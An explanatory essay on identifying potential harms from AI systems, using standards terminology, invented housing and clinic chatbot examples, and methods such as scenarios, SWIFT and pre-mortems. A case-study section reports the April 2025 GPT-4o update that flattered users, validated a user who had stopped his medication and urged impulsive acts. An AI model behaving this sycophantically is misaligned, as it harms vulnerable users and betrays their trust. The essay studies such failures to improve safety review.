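# Identifying potential harms from AI systems with several complementary methods

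## What is a potential harmful event, and what does it take to identify one?

Hazard identification means listing, in advance, the ways a system could hurt someone or cause a loss. Engineers have done this for decades in chemical plants, aircraft and factories. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence now do it too, partly because some laws require it and partly because AI systems are often used in places their developers have never seen.

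Identifying potential harms produces a list of potential harmful events. Each event is something that could happen to a particular kind of person in a particular setting and result in a loss. Any procedure that produces such a list is an identification method. There are many methods, from imagining scenarios to reading reports of past accidents, and most require some prior agreement about what belongs on the list.

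### Hazard, failure mode, event, harm

Much of the vocabulary comes from a guide for people who write safety standards, published by two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The previous edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), used the narrower term "physical injury", so the definition of harm has already widened once. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique of how AI developers borrow from safety engineering, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report that safety engineers increasingly count some psychological harm as well. AI systems call for a still wider definition. Someone wrongly turned down by a benefits system loses money without being injured, and a court that receives filings with invented precedents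 loses time and trust. For AI, harm is best defined as injury or loss to people, groups, property, institutions or the environment.

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A housing association runs a chatbot through which tenants report faults and check repair dates. To answer, the chatbot reads the tenant's file, which includes their current address. One tenant has moved to escape a violent former partner. The former partner, posing as her, asks the chatbot when the plumber is coming and to which flat, and it gives him her new address. He goes there and attacks her.

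The hazard is the chatbot's access to addresses, combined with its ability to send them to whoever is typing. It existed from the first day of operation and would exist even if nobody had exploited it. A failure mode is narrower. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as the "manner in which failure occurs" and gives the examples of a valve that does not open and a software timeout that runs out too early. In the housing case, the failure mode could be that the chatbot, which should ask for a tenant number before giving out any details, skips the question when the message concerns a repair already scheduled. The harmful event is the whole occurrence, from the false message to the attack, and the harm is the woman's injuries and her having to leave her home.

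Suppose instead that the chatbot asks for the number every time, but the former partner has it from an old letter. Electropedia's entry *failure* (2015) defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". By that definition nothing has failed, because the chatbot met its specification, yet the woman is just as badly hurt. A team that looks only for failures will miss this event. It will also find many failures that hurt no one, such as when the chatbot skips its question with a genuine tenant.

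The 1999 guide defined a "harmful event" as an occurrence in which a hazardous situation results in harm. The 2014 edition replaced the term with "hazardous event", which only has to be capable of causing harm. The process industries kept both terms. According to *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a summary by the consultancy Primatech of a standard for plant safety systems, a hazardous event becomes a harmful event once it has caused harm, which depends on who is exposed and whether they can escape. The older term is more useful for AI because the writer has to describe the harm that results. For example, sending out an address is a hazardous event. Most tenants would find it an annoyance, but for one of them it leads to an assault, which makes it a harmful event.

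An event can be gradual, and it can be something the system fails to do. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces ISO's general risk vocabulary, counts it as an event when something expected does not happen. Electropedia's entry *hazardous event* (2013) allows for events that extend over a long period. A list of potential harmful events should therefore include a chatbot failing to pass on a report of a gas smell. It should also include a chatbot giving worse answers for two years to tenants who write poor English, even though no single day would look like an accident.

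AI safety work often uses the terms "hazard" and "hazardous event" loosely. Feakins and colleagues complain that it focuses on what models can do, and they ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once the damage runs to billions of dollars. Their worked example is open to a similar complaint. It classifies a model's capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as hazardous events, along with "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Both are standing properties of a model, so they are hazards under the definitions Feakins and colleagues quote. The mistake matters in practice because listing a capability doesn't show who would use it, where, or against whom.

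### Why identification comes first

In ISO's vocabulary, identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. The next stage, analysis, means working out how likely and how severe each one is. Evaluation then compares the result with what the organisation has decided it can tolerate. Treatment, which safety engineers usually call mitigation or risk reduction, follows evaluation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, apply the same sequence to the most capable AI models, but start with a planning stage. They add that in practice many techniques span several stages.

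If a harmful event has not been identified, nobody estimates its probability, decides whether to accept it, or designs a safeguard against it, though a safeguard built for another purpose may happen to stop it. For this reason, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO report on risk assessment for machines, calls identification the most important step. A note in the ISO vocabulary adds that residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, "can contain unidentified risk". A manager who signs off the residual risk of an AI system is therefore also accepting any harmful events that nobody identified.

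It makes sense to list potential harmful events before rating them, because a group that rates each idea as it comes up will tend to drop the ones that sound unlikely before anyone has looked into them. In a handbook that dates from 2011, NASA (2023) has people write down only the scenario at this point and leave its likelihood and the size of its consequence to the analysis step. NASA still asks them whether the event is possible at all, so the two steps are not completely separate.

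### How to write an event down

"Privacy risk" is the sort of entry that fills many lists. Here is the housing case again, as a full statement:

> A man messages a housing association's public chatbot from his own phone, gives an old tenant number he has kept, and asks about the next repair. The chatbot replies with the tenant's new address. The tenant had moved to escape him, and he attacks her at home.

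The statement gives the behaviour of the system (it sends an address), the circumstance (the request comes from someone with an old number), the place of use (a public channel, open to any phone), the person harmed and the consequence. With these details, an engineer can test whether old numbers still work, and a support worker can estimate how many tenants need to keep their address secret. Someone may also ask why the chatbot has to send addresses at all, since tenants know where they live. The phrase "privacy risk" is too general to prompt these steps, and would apply equally well to a leaked marketing list.

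The same rule applies in machine safety. The report from the Bureau of Indian Standards calls for describing harm in specific terms, such as "fingers crushed by down-stroke of press when adjusting work-piece" rather than just "crushing".

NASA's handbook gives a template with four slots: a current condition, a departure from the plan that the condition makes possible, the asset affected, and the consequence. In its example, little is known about the atmosphere of "Planet X", and the spacecraft carries radioactive material. The craft may meet unexpected conditions while using the atmosphere to brake. It may then break up and contaminate the planet. NASA (2024) has since replaced the handbook, but slides from its Safety and Mission Assurance Directorate (2024) use much the same template, without the asset.

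To suit AI, the template needs one change, a separate slot for the person harmed. NASA defines a consequence as a failure to meet the project's own requirements, and an asset as something the organisation is responsible for. A person outside the organisation therefore appears in such a statement only if a requirement already protects her. The tenant in the housing case is the sort of person nobody wrote a requirement for, so the unchanged template would leave her out.

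Two of the handbook's rules carry over well. First, the condition has to be a fact that someone else can check, which keeps the list from filling up with pure speculation. Second, the statement must leave out any fix that is not yet part of the plan. Otherwise it understates the harm. The assault, for example, becomes "extra cost of an identity check", and a reader no longer sees why the check was worth having. Ideas for fixes go into a separate description. Existing safeguards are also worth noting, and the machinery report calls for recording their effectiveness too.

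Other parts of NASA's procedure suit AI less well. It puts eight questions to every entry, including whether anything can be done about the risk, and treats the entry as invalid if any answer is "no" or "unknown". This rule is sensible for a spacecraft, where engineers know most of the parts. But for a new AI system the answer is often "unknown", so the rule would throw out the entries that most need investigation. It is probably better to keep them and record their assumptions. Ziosi and colleagues want the risk register, the maintained record of identified events, to show the scope and assumptions behind the entries, the method used to find them, and what has changed since.

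There is no settled answer to how detailed a statement of a harmful event should be, and Primatech observes of industrial plants that hazardous events "cannot be defined in a unique way". A workable test is whether a further detail would change what somebody does about the event. By this test, the statement would include the fact that the man has an old tenant number, but not the kind of repair he asks about.

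### Where to look

The search for potential harmful events has two dimensions. The first is the use environment, meaning the setting in which the system runs, with its users, languages, connected tools, workload and physical surroundings. The second is how things go wrong: through technical failure, human error in working with the system, or misuse, which is any use outside the intended purpose, whether malicious, careless or well meant. Together they form a grid, and a small part of it for the housing chatbot might look like this:

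| Use environment | Technical failure | Human error | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant at home at night, on a phone | The chatbot files a gas smell as a routine repair | The tenant takes an automatic receipt for a promise that someone is coming | A former partner writes in the tenant's name |
| Call centre on a busy Monday | The chatbot attaches a report to the wrong flat | A clerk approves a batch of draft replies unread | A clerk looks up a neighbour's file |
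| Plumber's phone, on site | The chatbot's summary omits an asbestos warning | The plumber confuses two jobs in the summary | The plumber passes a door code to a friend |

These are starting points, and each needs to be developed into a full statement. The rows matter because the same hazard can lead to quite different events in different settings. The 2014 ISO/IEC guide makes this point about products in general, and notes that a workplace often allows more control over risk than a home does. AI developers tend to neglect the setting. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks deal mostly with a model's capabilities and tendencies, and less systematically with where and how people will use it.

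People can search the grid in two directions. In a forward search, they start from a cause and work out what follows. Suppose the chatbot files a report of a gas smell as routine. The report then waits in a queue until Monday, the tenant doesn't ring the emergency line because they have a receipt, and the gas keeps leaking through the weekend. In O'Reilly's textbook *Risk Assessment*, the analyst establishes where and when each hazard is present, what could trigger it, and the pathways by which it could lead to a hazardous event.

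A backward search starts from a harm, such as a tenant dying of carbon monoxide poisoning, and works back to how the chatbot could have contributed. Perhaps no engineer came. Perhaps the tenant wrote about headaches but never mentioned the boiler, and the chatbot closed the conversation because it found no fault to log. A forward search would probably not find this scenario quickly, because it starts from component failures, and nobody would list "the user mentions headaches" as one.

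The machinery report calls the backward search "top-down" and the forward search "bottom-up". Working back from harms usually starts with a checklist of harms, and an inexperienced team may not notice that it is incomplete. Working forward from causes can be more thorough, but it can also take too long to be practical. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, review techniques from other industries for use by developers of very capable AI. They recommend one technique of each kind and advise against relying on a single technique. The chemical company ICI went further and studied each plant six times, from the first concept until after start-up. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Assess Hazards* explains that early changes are easier to make and that looking several times in different ways is likely to find more hazards. Searching in both directions could still miss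 an event whose cause and harm are both unfamiliar.

### The clinic assistant

From here on, the running example is a second invented system. A chain of clinics has bought an assistant built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Patients write to it from their phones, in English or Spanish. It answers their questions about appointments, tests, medicines and what to do after a visit, and it books, moves and cancels appointments directly in the clinics' calendar.

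The assistant also sorts the messages. It places any that appear urgent in a queue, where a nurse reads them and decides what to do next. Replies to all other messages go to the patient without staff reading them first. The people around the system include the patients, relatives who write on a patient's behalf, the receptionists who work from the same calendar, and the nurse. An outside company developed the language model for general use, and the clinics' own staff wrote the instructions for how it should behave with patients.

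## Why does reviewing each kind of risk separately miss some harms?

The clinics will probably use separate review, in which different people assess each kind of risk on its own. A security specialist tries to break into the assistant, a privacy officer follows the patients' data, a third person compares the answers in English and Spanish, and a doctor checks the medical advice. If all four reports are good, the clinics launch the assistant. Separate review has strengths, but it misses some harms. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is an unusually well documented example.

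### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI replaced it with a new version that turned out to be sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

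OpenAI checked each new model in several ways. Staff ran it on fixed sets of test questions, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations, covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users but also covered answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also checked for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it used red teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave harmfully. In-house experts spent time talking to each model. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how they used it.

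The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal, a score that steers training towards some replies and away from others. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

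The offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that these users were also more likely to come back every day. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test and released it. By Sunday 27 April, this was clearly a mistake. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

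### Two different failures

No evaluation in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibited it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such an evaluation in 2022. OpenAI's existing checks were also poorly suited to catching the problem. The safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users, but here the user was the person at risk. The A/B test measured approval, which flattery probably raised.

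The other failure came later, when OpenAI overruled the warning it did get. In his commentary on OpenAI's account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls it the "biggest miss" that the automated tests outweighed the hands-on checks. Lambert (2025) offers a reason in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, which makes it easy to assume that they cover everything and to give less weight to anything unmeasured.

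It is not clear how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal testing, in which case OpenAI's launch process missed concerns that its own staff had identified.

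The two failures need different remedies. A better search for harms would have helped with the missing test, but it would have done less for the overruled warning, because the testers had already noticed something. By OpenAI's account, they had a feeling but hadn't identified who might be harmed or how. Written as a harmful event, it might have read: "A man tells ChatGPT that he has stopped taking his medication. ChatGPT congratulates him, he stays off it, and he has a breakdown." Anyone at OpenAI could then have tested the new model's reply to that message. OpenAI has since promised to address both failures by adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

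### When every part works

The GPT-4o update was probably a case of interaction, in which the harm comes from how the parts combine. The parts were training changes, whose effects are hard to trace, so a simpler, hypothetical case involving the clinic assistant shows the mechanism more clearly.

The security specialist has the app sign patients out after ten idle minutes. The privacy officer has it erase each conversation at sign-out, so that a relative who picks up the phone can't read it. The doctor tests the advice on medicines with questions that mention what else the patient takes, and finds it sound. A patient then writes that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks when her next test is due. An hour later she signs in again and asks what she can take for a sore back. The assistant no longer has her earlier message, so it suggests ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in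 people who take warfarin.

The sign-out, the erasure and the advice all met their specifications, and the patient would not have been harmed if any one of them had been absent. A very careful doctor would have made the assistant ask about other medicines every time, but the best reason to do so came from the other two reviewers' decisions, which nobody had thought to send her.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists several ways in which experts overlook paths to disaster in older technologies. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables were too close together. Both accidents began with a failure, but levees can increase flood damage even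 when they work as intended. Because they hold back most floods, people feel safe and build behind them, and the rare flood that gets through can then be so destructive that the average yearly loss is higher than before. An engineer who inspected only the levee would find nothing wrong with it. Safety engineers can trace such interactions with a method called STPA, but reviewing each risk separately includes no step that calls for it.

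An organisation could also review combinations of risks, but this would take a lot of work. Ten kinds of risk form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs and 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 triples, one of which covers the warfarin case. Most of these combinations are probably harmless, but spending a day on each would take 33 working weeks, and the larger combinations would still be left. In practice, nobody is responsible for any of them. A reviewer who notices something odd in a colleague's area has no duty to pursue it and may not know enough to try.

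Some harms fall outside every category rather than combining several. Before the clinics bought the assistant, a receptionist might have noticed that an elderly man who rang every week had begun to sound confused, and mentioned it to a doctor. Now he types his questions, so nobody hears his voice. The assistant's answers to him are correct, his data is safe, and he would get the same service in Spanish, so none of the four reviewers has anything to report.

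The same gap can continue after launch. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Yet by March 2025, a month before the update, its chief executive had already received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Georgetown Law adds that OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before release ten days before the update, though the old category probably would not have led anyone to test for flattery.

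### Out of sight, out of mind

Experienced reviewers may not notice what a list leaves out, even if it ends with a line for everything else. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested something close to this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012). They used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. The failure was a car that would not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh called "all other problems".

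The experimenters showed the full tree to 93 people. Two smaller groups of college students each saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The experimenters warned them in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

People who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "other". Without those three branches, "other" should have risen to 46.8% if people had noticed the missing causes and counted them there. The students who saw the shortened tree put it at 14.0%. The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The table uses figures from Slovic and colleagues, and its last column divides the actual rise in "other" by the expected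 rise.

| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", expected | "Other", estimated | Missing share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. The mechanics' results were somewhat better than that implies, although the groups were small and even the mechanics missed more than half of what had been left out. In a further experiment, laypeople who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. This result should worry a manager who approves an AI system based on a page of headings, because a shorter list could make the system look safer.

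Later researchers found the effect again but disagreed about its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. Their results supported the main one, availability, which holds that people judge by what comes easily to mind, and a branch on the page comes to mind more easily than one that isn't there. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belonged to strengthened the effect, but doubts about the tree's credibility did not contribute.

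Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. They think people begin by giving every option an equal share and then adjust too little. Going from seven branches to four raises an equal share from 14% to 25%, so "other" would grow somewhat whether or not anyone thought about the missing causes. If they are right, the car experiment partly measures how people divide probability among the options they are shown, which a reviewer looking for harms doesn't have to do. A large replication by Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, supports the equal-shares tendency, but in a weaker form. They repeated a set of experiments from 2003, not the car study, with 603 Americans. According to a summary by Espinosa (2025), *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned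 framing*, one effect matched the original, seven were smaller and two were indistinguishable from zero.

In the experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree, but they still did not allow for everything that was missing. Fox and Clemen found the bias they studied even among leading experts in decision analysis. None of this work involved AI or asked anyone to search for harms, so it doesn't show how many events an AI review would miss. It does give good reason to doubt that a line marked "other" will make up for the gaps in a list.

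### The case for separate review

Reviewing each kind of risk separately lets specialists examine it in depth. Finding out whether an attacker can get into the clinics' calendar takes someone who knows how attackers work, and a general discussion among colleagues can't replace that expertise. Separate review also makes responsibility clear. If patient data leaks, the clinics know who was supposed to check for leaks, and that person knew beforehand that it was their job.

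A specialist can also run the same tests on each new version, which makes the results comparable. This is useful, but a comparison with the previous version shows only whether things have got worse. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI went back to the March version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out was itself too sycophantic. That version remained the default.

Lists also help people remember risks. In the fault-tree experiments, which are usually cited as a warning about lists, people who saw the full tree gave far more weight to the causes left out of the other version than people who had to think of those causes unaided. A better list may therefore fix the problems of a bad one. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification* (Emmons et al., 2018) proposes a checklist to counter bias when people identify risks in aerospace projects. The proposal rests on earlier research and surveys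 of expert judgment, which are modest evidence that the checklist would uncover more risks.

Sycophancy was a known problem before the GPT-4o case, and a test that someone was responsible for and that could block a launch would probably have caught it. A defender of separate review could therefore argue that OpenAI just needed one more category, which it has now added. That is a good argument for sycophancy, but a new category can only cover a harm that somebody has already named. If the harm is named because of an accident, the category comes too late for the first people harmed. Adding an eleventh kind of risk to the list of ten also creates ten new pairs of risks.

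### What to add

Reviewing each kind of risk separately needs to be combined with a search that starts from the whole system and the people around it, without categories. The car experiments suggest that if the clinics' staff begin with the category headings, they will think mostly of what the headings mention. It is better for them to list possible events first, then use the categories to check for any known risks they forgot.

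Someone also has to be responsible for events that are no reviewer's job or several reviewers' job. That person needs the authority to delay a release and access to all the reviewers' decisions, including those that look purely technical, such as when to sign a patient out.

Deciding how much a vague warning should count is harder. Lambert notes that odd-seeming models are common and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them, so a company that stopped for every uneasy tester might release very little. A reasonable compromise is to delay the launch long enough to identify the specific event the tester fears and test for it. If the tester still can't say who might be hurt after a few days, the case for waiting is weaker, though OpenAI's experience is a reason not to dismiss it.

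The specialists are still needed. Someone who followed a patient through an evening with the clinics' app would soon notice that it forgets what she said before dinner, but they would need the doctor to recognize that ibuprofen was the wrong answer.

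## How do scenarios bring harms to light?

Imagining a patient using the clinics' app over an evening is a simple form of scenario analysis. In the full method, a team describes particular people using the system in a particular setting, changes one condition, works out the consequences, and writes down any harmful events.

People write scenarios to explore what could happen, not to forecast what will, so a scenario only has to be plausible. It can also show how the people around a technology affect one another. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of AI in the news, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and colleagues argue that such scenarios are especially good for finding new issues. Diakopoulos had already used scenarios to explore what deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, might do to the 2020 US presidential election.

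*Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), which also deals with AI in the news, defines a scenario as a short story with a time and place, characters who have motives and goals, and a plot. Motives are easy to leave out, but they often determine what happens. For example, a patient who hates to bother people on a holiday will act differently from one who calls at the first twinge.

### A holiday weekend

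Suppose the clinics' team chooses the Sunday of a three-day holiday weekend. A man who had a knee operation ten days ago has a swollen, sore calf. He doesn't want to spend the holiday in an emergency department, so at eight in the morning he asks the assistant whether this is normal. The assistant correctly treats the message as urgent, places it in the nurse's queue and tells him that a nurse will read it.

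The team now varies only the staffing and keeps the man, his symptoms and the assistant's reply the same, so any difference in the outcome comes from the staffing. If the usual Sunday nurse is on duty, she reads the message within an hour and sends him to hospital. If she also has to answer the phones, she reads it in the early afternoon, which is probably still soon enough. If she is ill and nobody replaces her, nobody reads the message until eight on Tuesday, two days after he wrote, because Monday is the holiday.

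Next, the team follows the consequences. The man stays at home because he expects to hear from a nurse, but he has a blood clot in his leg that can travel to his lungs and kill him. Patients who ask about parking get an answer in seconds because only urgent messages wait for a person, so on this weekend the assistant is slowest for the patients who need help most. If 15 urgent messages arrive each day, the nurse starts work on Tuesday with 30 of them, and she may read one too quickly.

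The last step is to extract the events. The instructions in *Simulating Policy Impacts* forbid the writer to state the harm or add any analysis, so that readers interpret the story for themselves. That is reasonable for a study of readers' opinions, but an engineer needs the harm in plain words:

> On a holiday weekend with no nurse on duty, the assistant puts a patient's message about a swollen calf in the urgent queue and tells him a nurse will read it. Nobody reads it for two days. He waits at home, a clot in his leg reaches his lungs, and he dies.

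The nurse's hurried reading on Tuesday would get a statement of its own.

A scenario that stops at "urgent messages may be delayed", before it reaches the harm, sounds like a complaint about service. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define scenario building as laying out the causal steps that link a hazard to a harm. They find that published examples for advanced AI usually cover only some of these steps.

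The condition that changes can also be a rule. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used a language model to rewrite existing stories about AI in the news to take account of a policy, such as a duty on publishers to provide tools for recognising AI-generated articles. The clinics could rewrite their Sunday scenario in the same way, with the assistant telling the man that no nurse will be in until Tuesday. They might then notice that he still doesn't know whether to go to hospital for a swollen calf.

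### Asking "what if?"

A team that chooses conditions from memory will probably choose the ones it already worries about. The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, provides prompts that help the team think of others. It began in the chemical industry as a quicker alternative to HAZOP, which examines a plant item by item.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* recommends a team of four to eight people, including a leader and someone to take notes. The team agrees on the system's boundaries, then takes one category of question at a time, such as human error or emergencies. Members first call out as many "what if" questions as they can without answering them yet, because discussion can make people forget their next question. When they run out of questions, they go back through the list, work out the consequences of each one and note which safeguards already exist. The leader may start with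 the questions that look most serious, as long as the team covers the rest.

There is also a checklist of prompts for each category. One passage in the Ministry's guidance recommends that the leader circulate it before the first session, but another advises against handing it out at all. It is probably better to hold the checklist back until the team has run out of ideas, because it could narrow people's thinking as the shortened fault trees did.

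The Ministry's prompts are meant for ships, but several suit a clinic surprisingly well, including staffing levels, shift patterns, hand-overs and what counts as an emergency. Part of the clinics' log sheet might look like this:

| Category | What if... | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | the Sunday nurse is ill and Monday is a holiday? | Urgent messages wait until Tuesday | None | No patient should be left waiting for a nurse who isn't there |
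| Hand-overs | a nurse opens a message just before her shift ends? | The next nurse assumes that she dealt with it | She may leave a note | The next nurse should be able to see what still needs an answer |
| Communications | new messages stop reaching the queue? | The nurse thinks it is a quiet day | A technician checks the link on weekdays | Staff should find out within the hour |
| Emergencies | a patient having a stroke writes that he feels "a bit odd"? | The assistant answers him and no nurse sees the message | A list of warning signs in the assistant's instructions | Vague symptoms should reach a person |

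The recommendations state an aim and leave the means open, as the Ministry advises, so that the designers can choose how to achieve it.

SWIFT depends on what the people taking part know. If nobody thinks to ask about hand-overs, the team will miss them, and a later reviewer will find the gap hard to spot because SWIFT has no formal structure to check the questions against. For very complex or dangerous parts of a system, the Ministry suggests using HAZOP as well. A failure mode analysis, which goes through a system part by part, may produce a different list.

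### Working back from an outcome

A fishbone diagram works backward from an outcome to its possible causes. The team writes the outcome at the head of the fish and draws the causes as bones along the spine. Koessler and Schuett describe the procedure as repeatedly asking "why?" or "how might that occur?", and they value it because it is simple and gives structure to a brainstorm.

For the clinics, the head could be "a patient with a blood clot goes untreated for two days". Why did he go untreated? He was waiting at home. Why was he waiting? The assistant had told him that a nurse would read his message. Why did it tell him that on a day when no nurse was working? The clinics' staff had written that sentence with weekdays in mind. Why did nobody correct it? The people who write the assistant's instructions never see the nurses' rota.

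This last answer is useful because the same problem will cause trouble on other days, such as when the nurses are at a training course. Other bones may have nothing to do with staffing. Perhaps the man got a leaflet about blood clots after his operation, but it was in English and he reads only Spanish. A team that had varied only the number of nurses would not have found this language problem.

### The pre-mortem

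In a pre-mortem, the team assumes the project has failed and tries to explain why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session. Once everyone has heard the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, people write down, on their own, every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too tactful to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager later reviews the list for ways to improve the plan.

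In one of Klein's examples, a pre-mortem brought out what people already knew about software for planning military air campaigns. A team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting said during the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The OpenAI testers who thought that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off might have benefited from a similar chance to speak up. At the clinics, a receptionist might write in a pre-mortem that patients kept turning up for appointments the assistant had moved, which she would be unlikely to say just after her manager had praised the new system.

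The technique owes much of its reputation to the claim that people get 30% better at correctly working out why something will happen if they imagine that it already has. Klein credits this finding to 1989 research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that, in that research, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

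In a later study, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, participants imagined that a new procedure for helping patients stop smoking had failed at their clinic. This is a sensible use of the technique, but the paper overstates the 1989 research. It credits that research with a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, whereas the research found that people listed more reasons.

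Most of the later trials measured confidence. Collins summarises an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students judge a university's plan for handling a possible security breach. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence more than imagining that it had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing the pre-mortem alone and doing it in a group. Lower confidence is appropriate when a plan is bad, but students can lose confidence without finding any real flaws.

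The best evidence on finding risks comes from Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, who compared the pre-mortem with ordinary brainstorming. Collins describes the trial, in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used, and the pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. The plan came from a real project, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at finding the hard-to-predict problems that the original planners had missed, which is close to what an AI team wants to do. But 101 people make only 17 to 25 teams of that size, or about ten for each technique, and brainstorming is not a very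 demanding baseline.

Imagining failure may also lead people to blame things outside their control. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) report on 2,345 people who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less confident, particularly compared with imagining success, but they also blamed more of the failure on factors such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These people were working on their own predictions and goals, so a team that reviews somebody else's plan may behave differently. Still, the clinics' staff might blame the company that built the language model and forget their own decision to leave the queue unread on holidays. It might help to require everyone to include at least one reason that starts with a decision the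 team made.

This evidence is too limited to support promising a manager 30% better foresight, but it is enough to justify holding a pre-mortem, which takes perhaps an hour.

### Stories written by users

People other than developers and staff can also write the scenarios. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, includes 56 papers in which such people took part in some way. In some, experts wrote the scenarios, in others people without a professional background in the technology did, and in others both did.

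For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), Kieslich and colleagues asked 106 people in the United States to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society, for better or worse, and to explain why these effects mattered to them. The researchers chose stories partly because a personal chatbot has no clearly defined purpose, which makes it hard to assess in the usual ways. They found that the effects people anticipated varied with their social background and attitudes to AI, so a team that collects stories from only one sort of user will probably get a lopsided list of effects.

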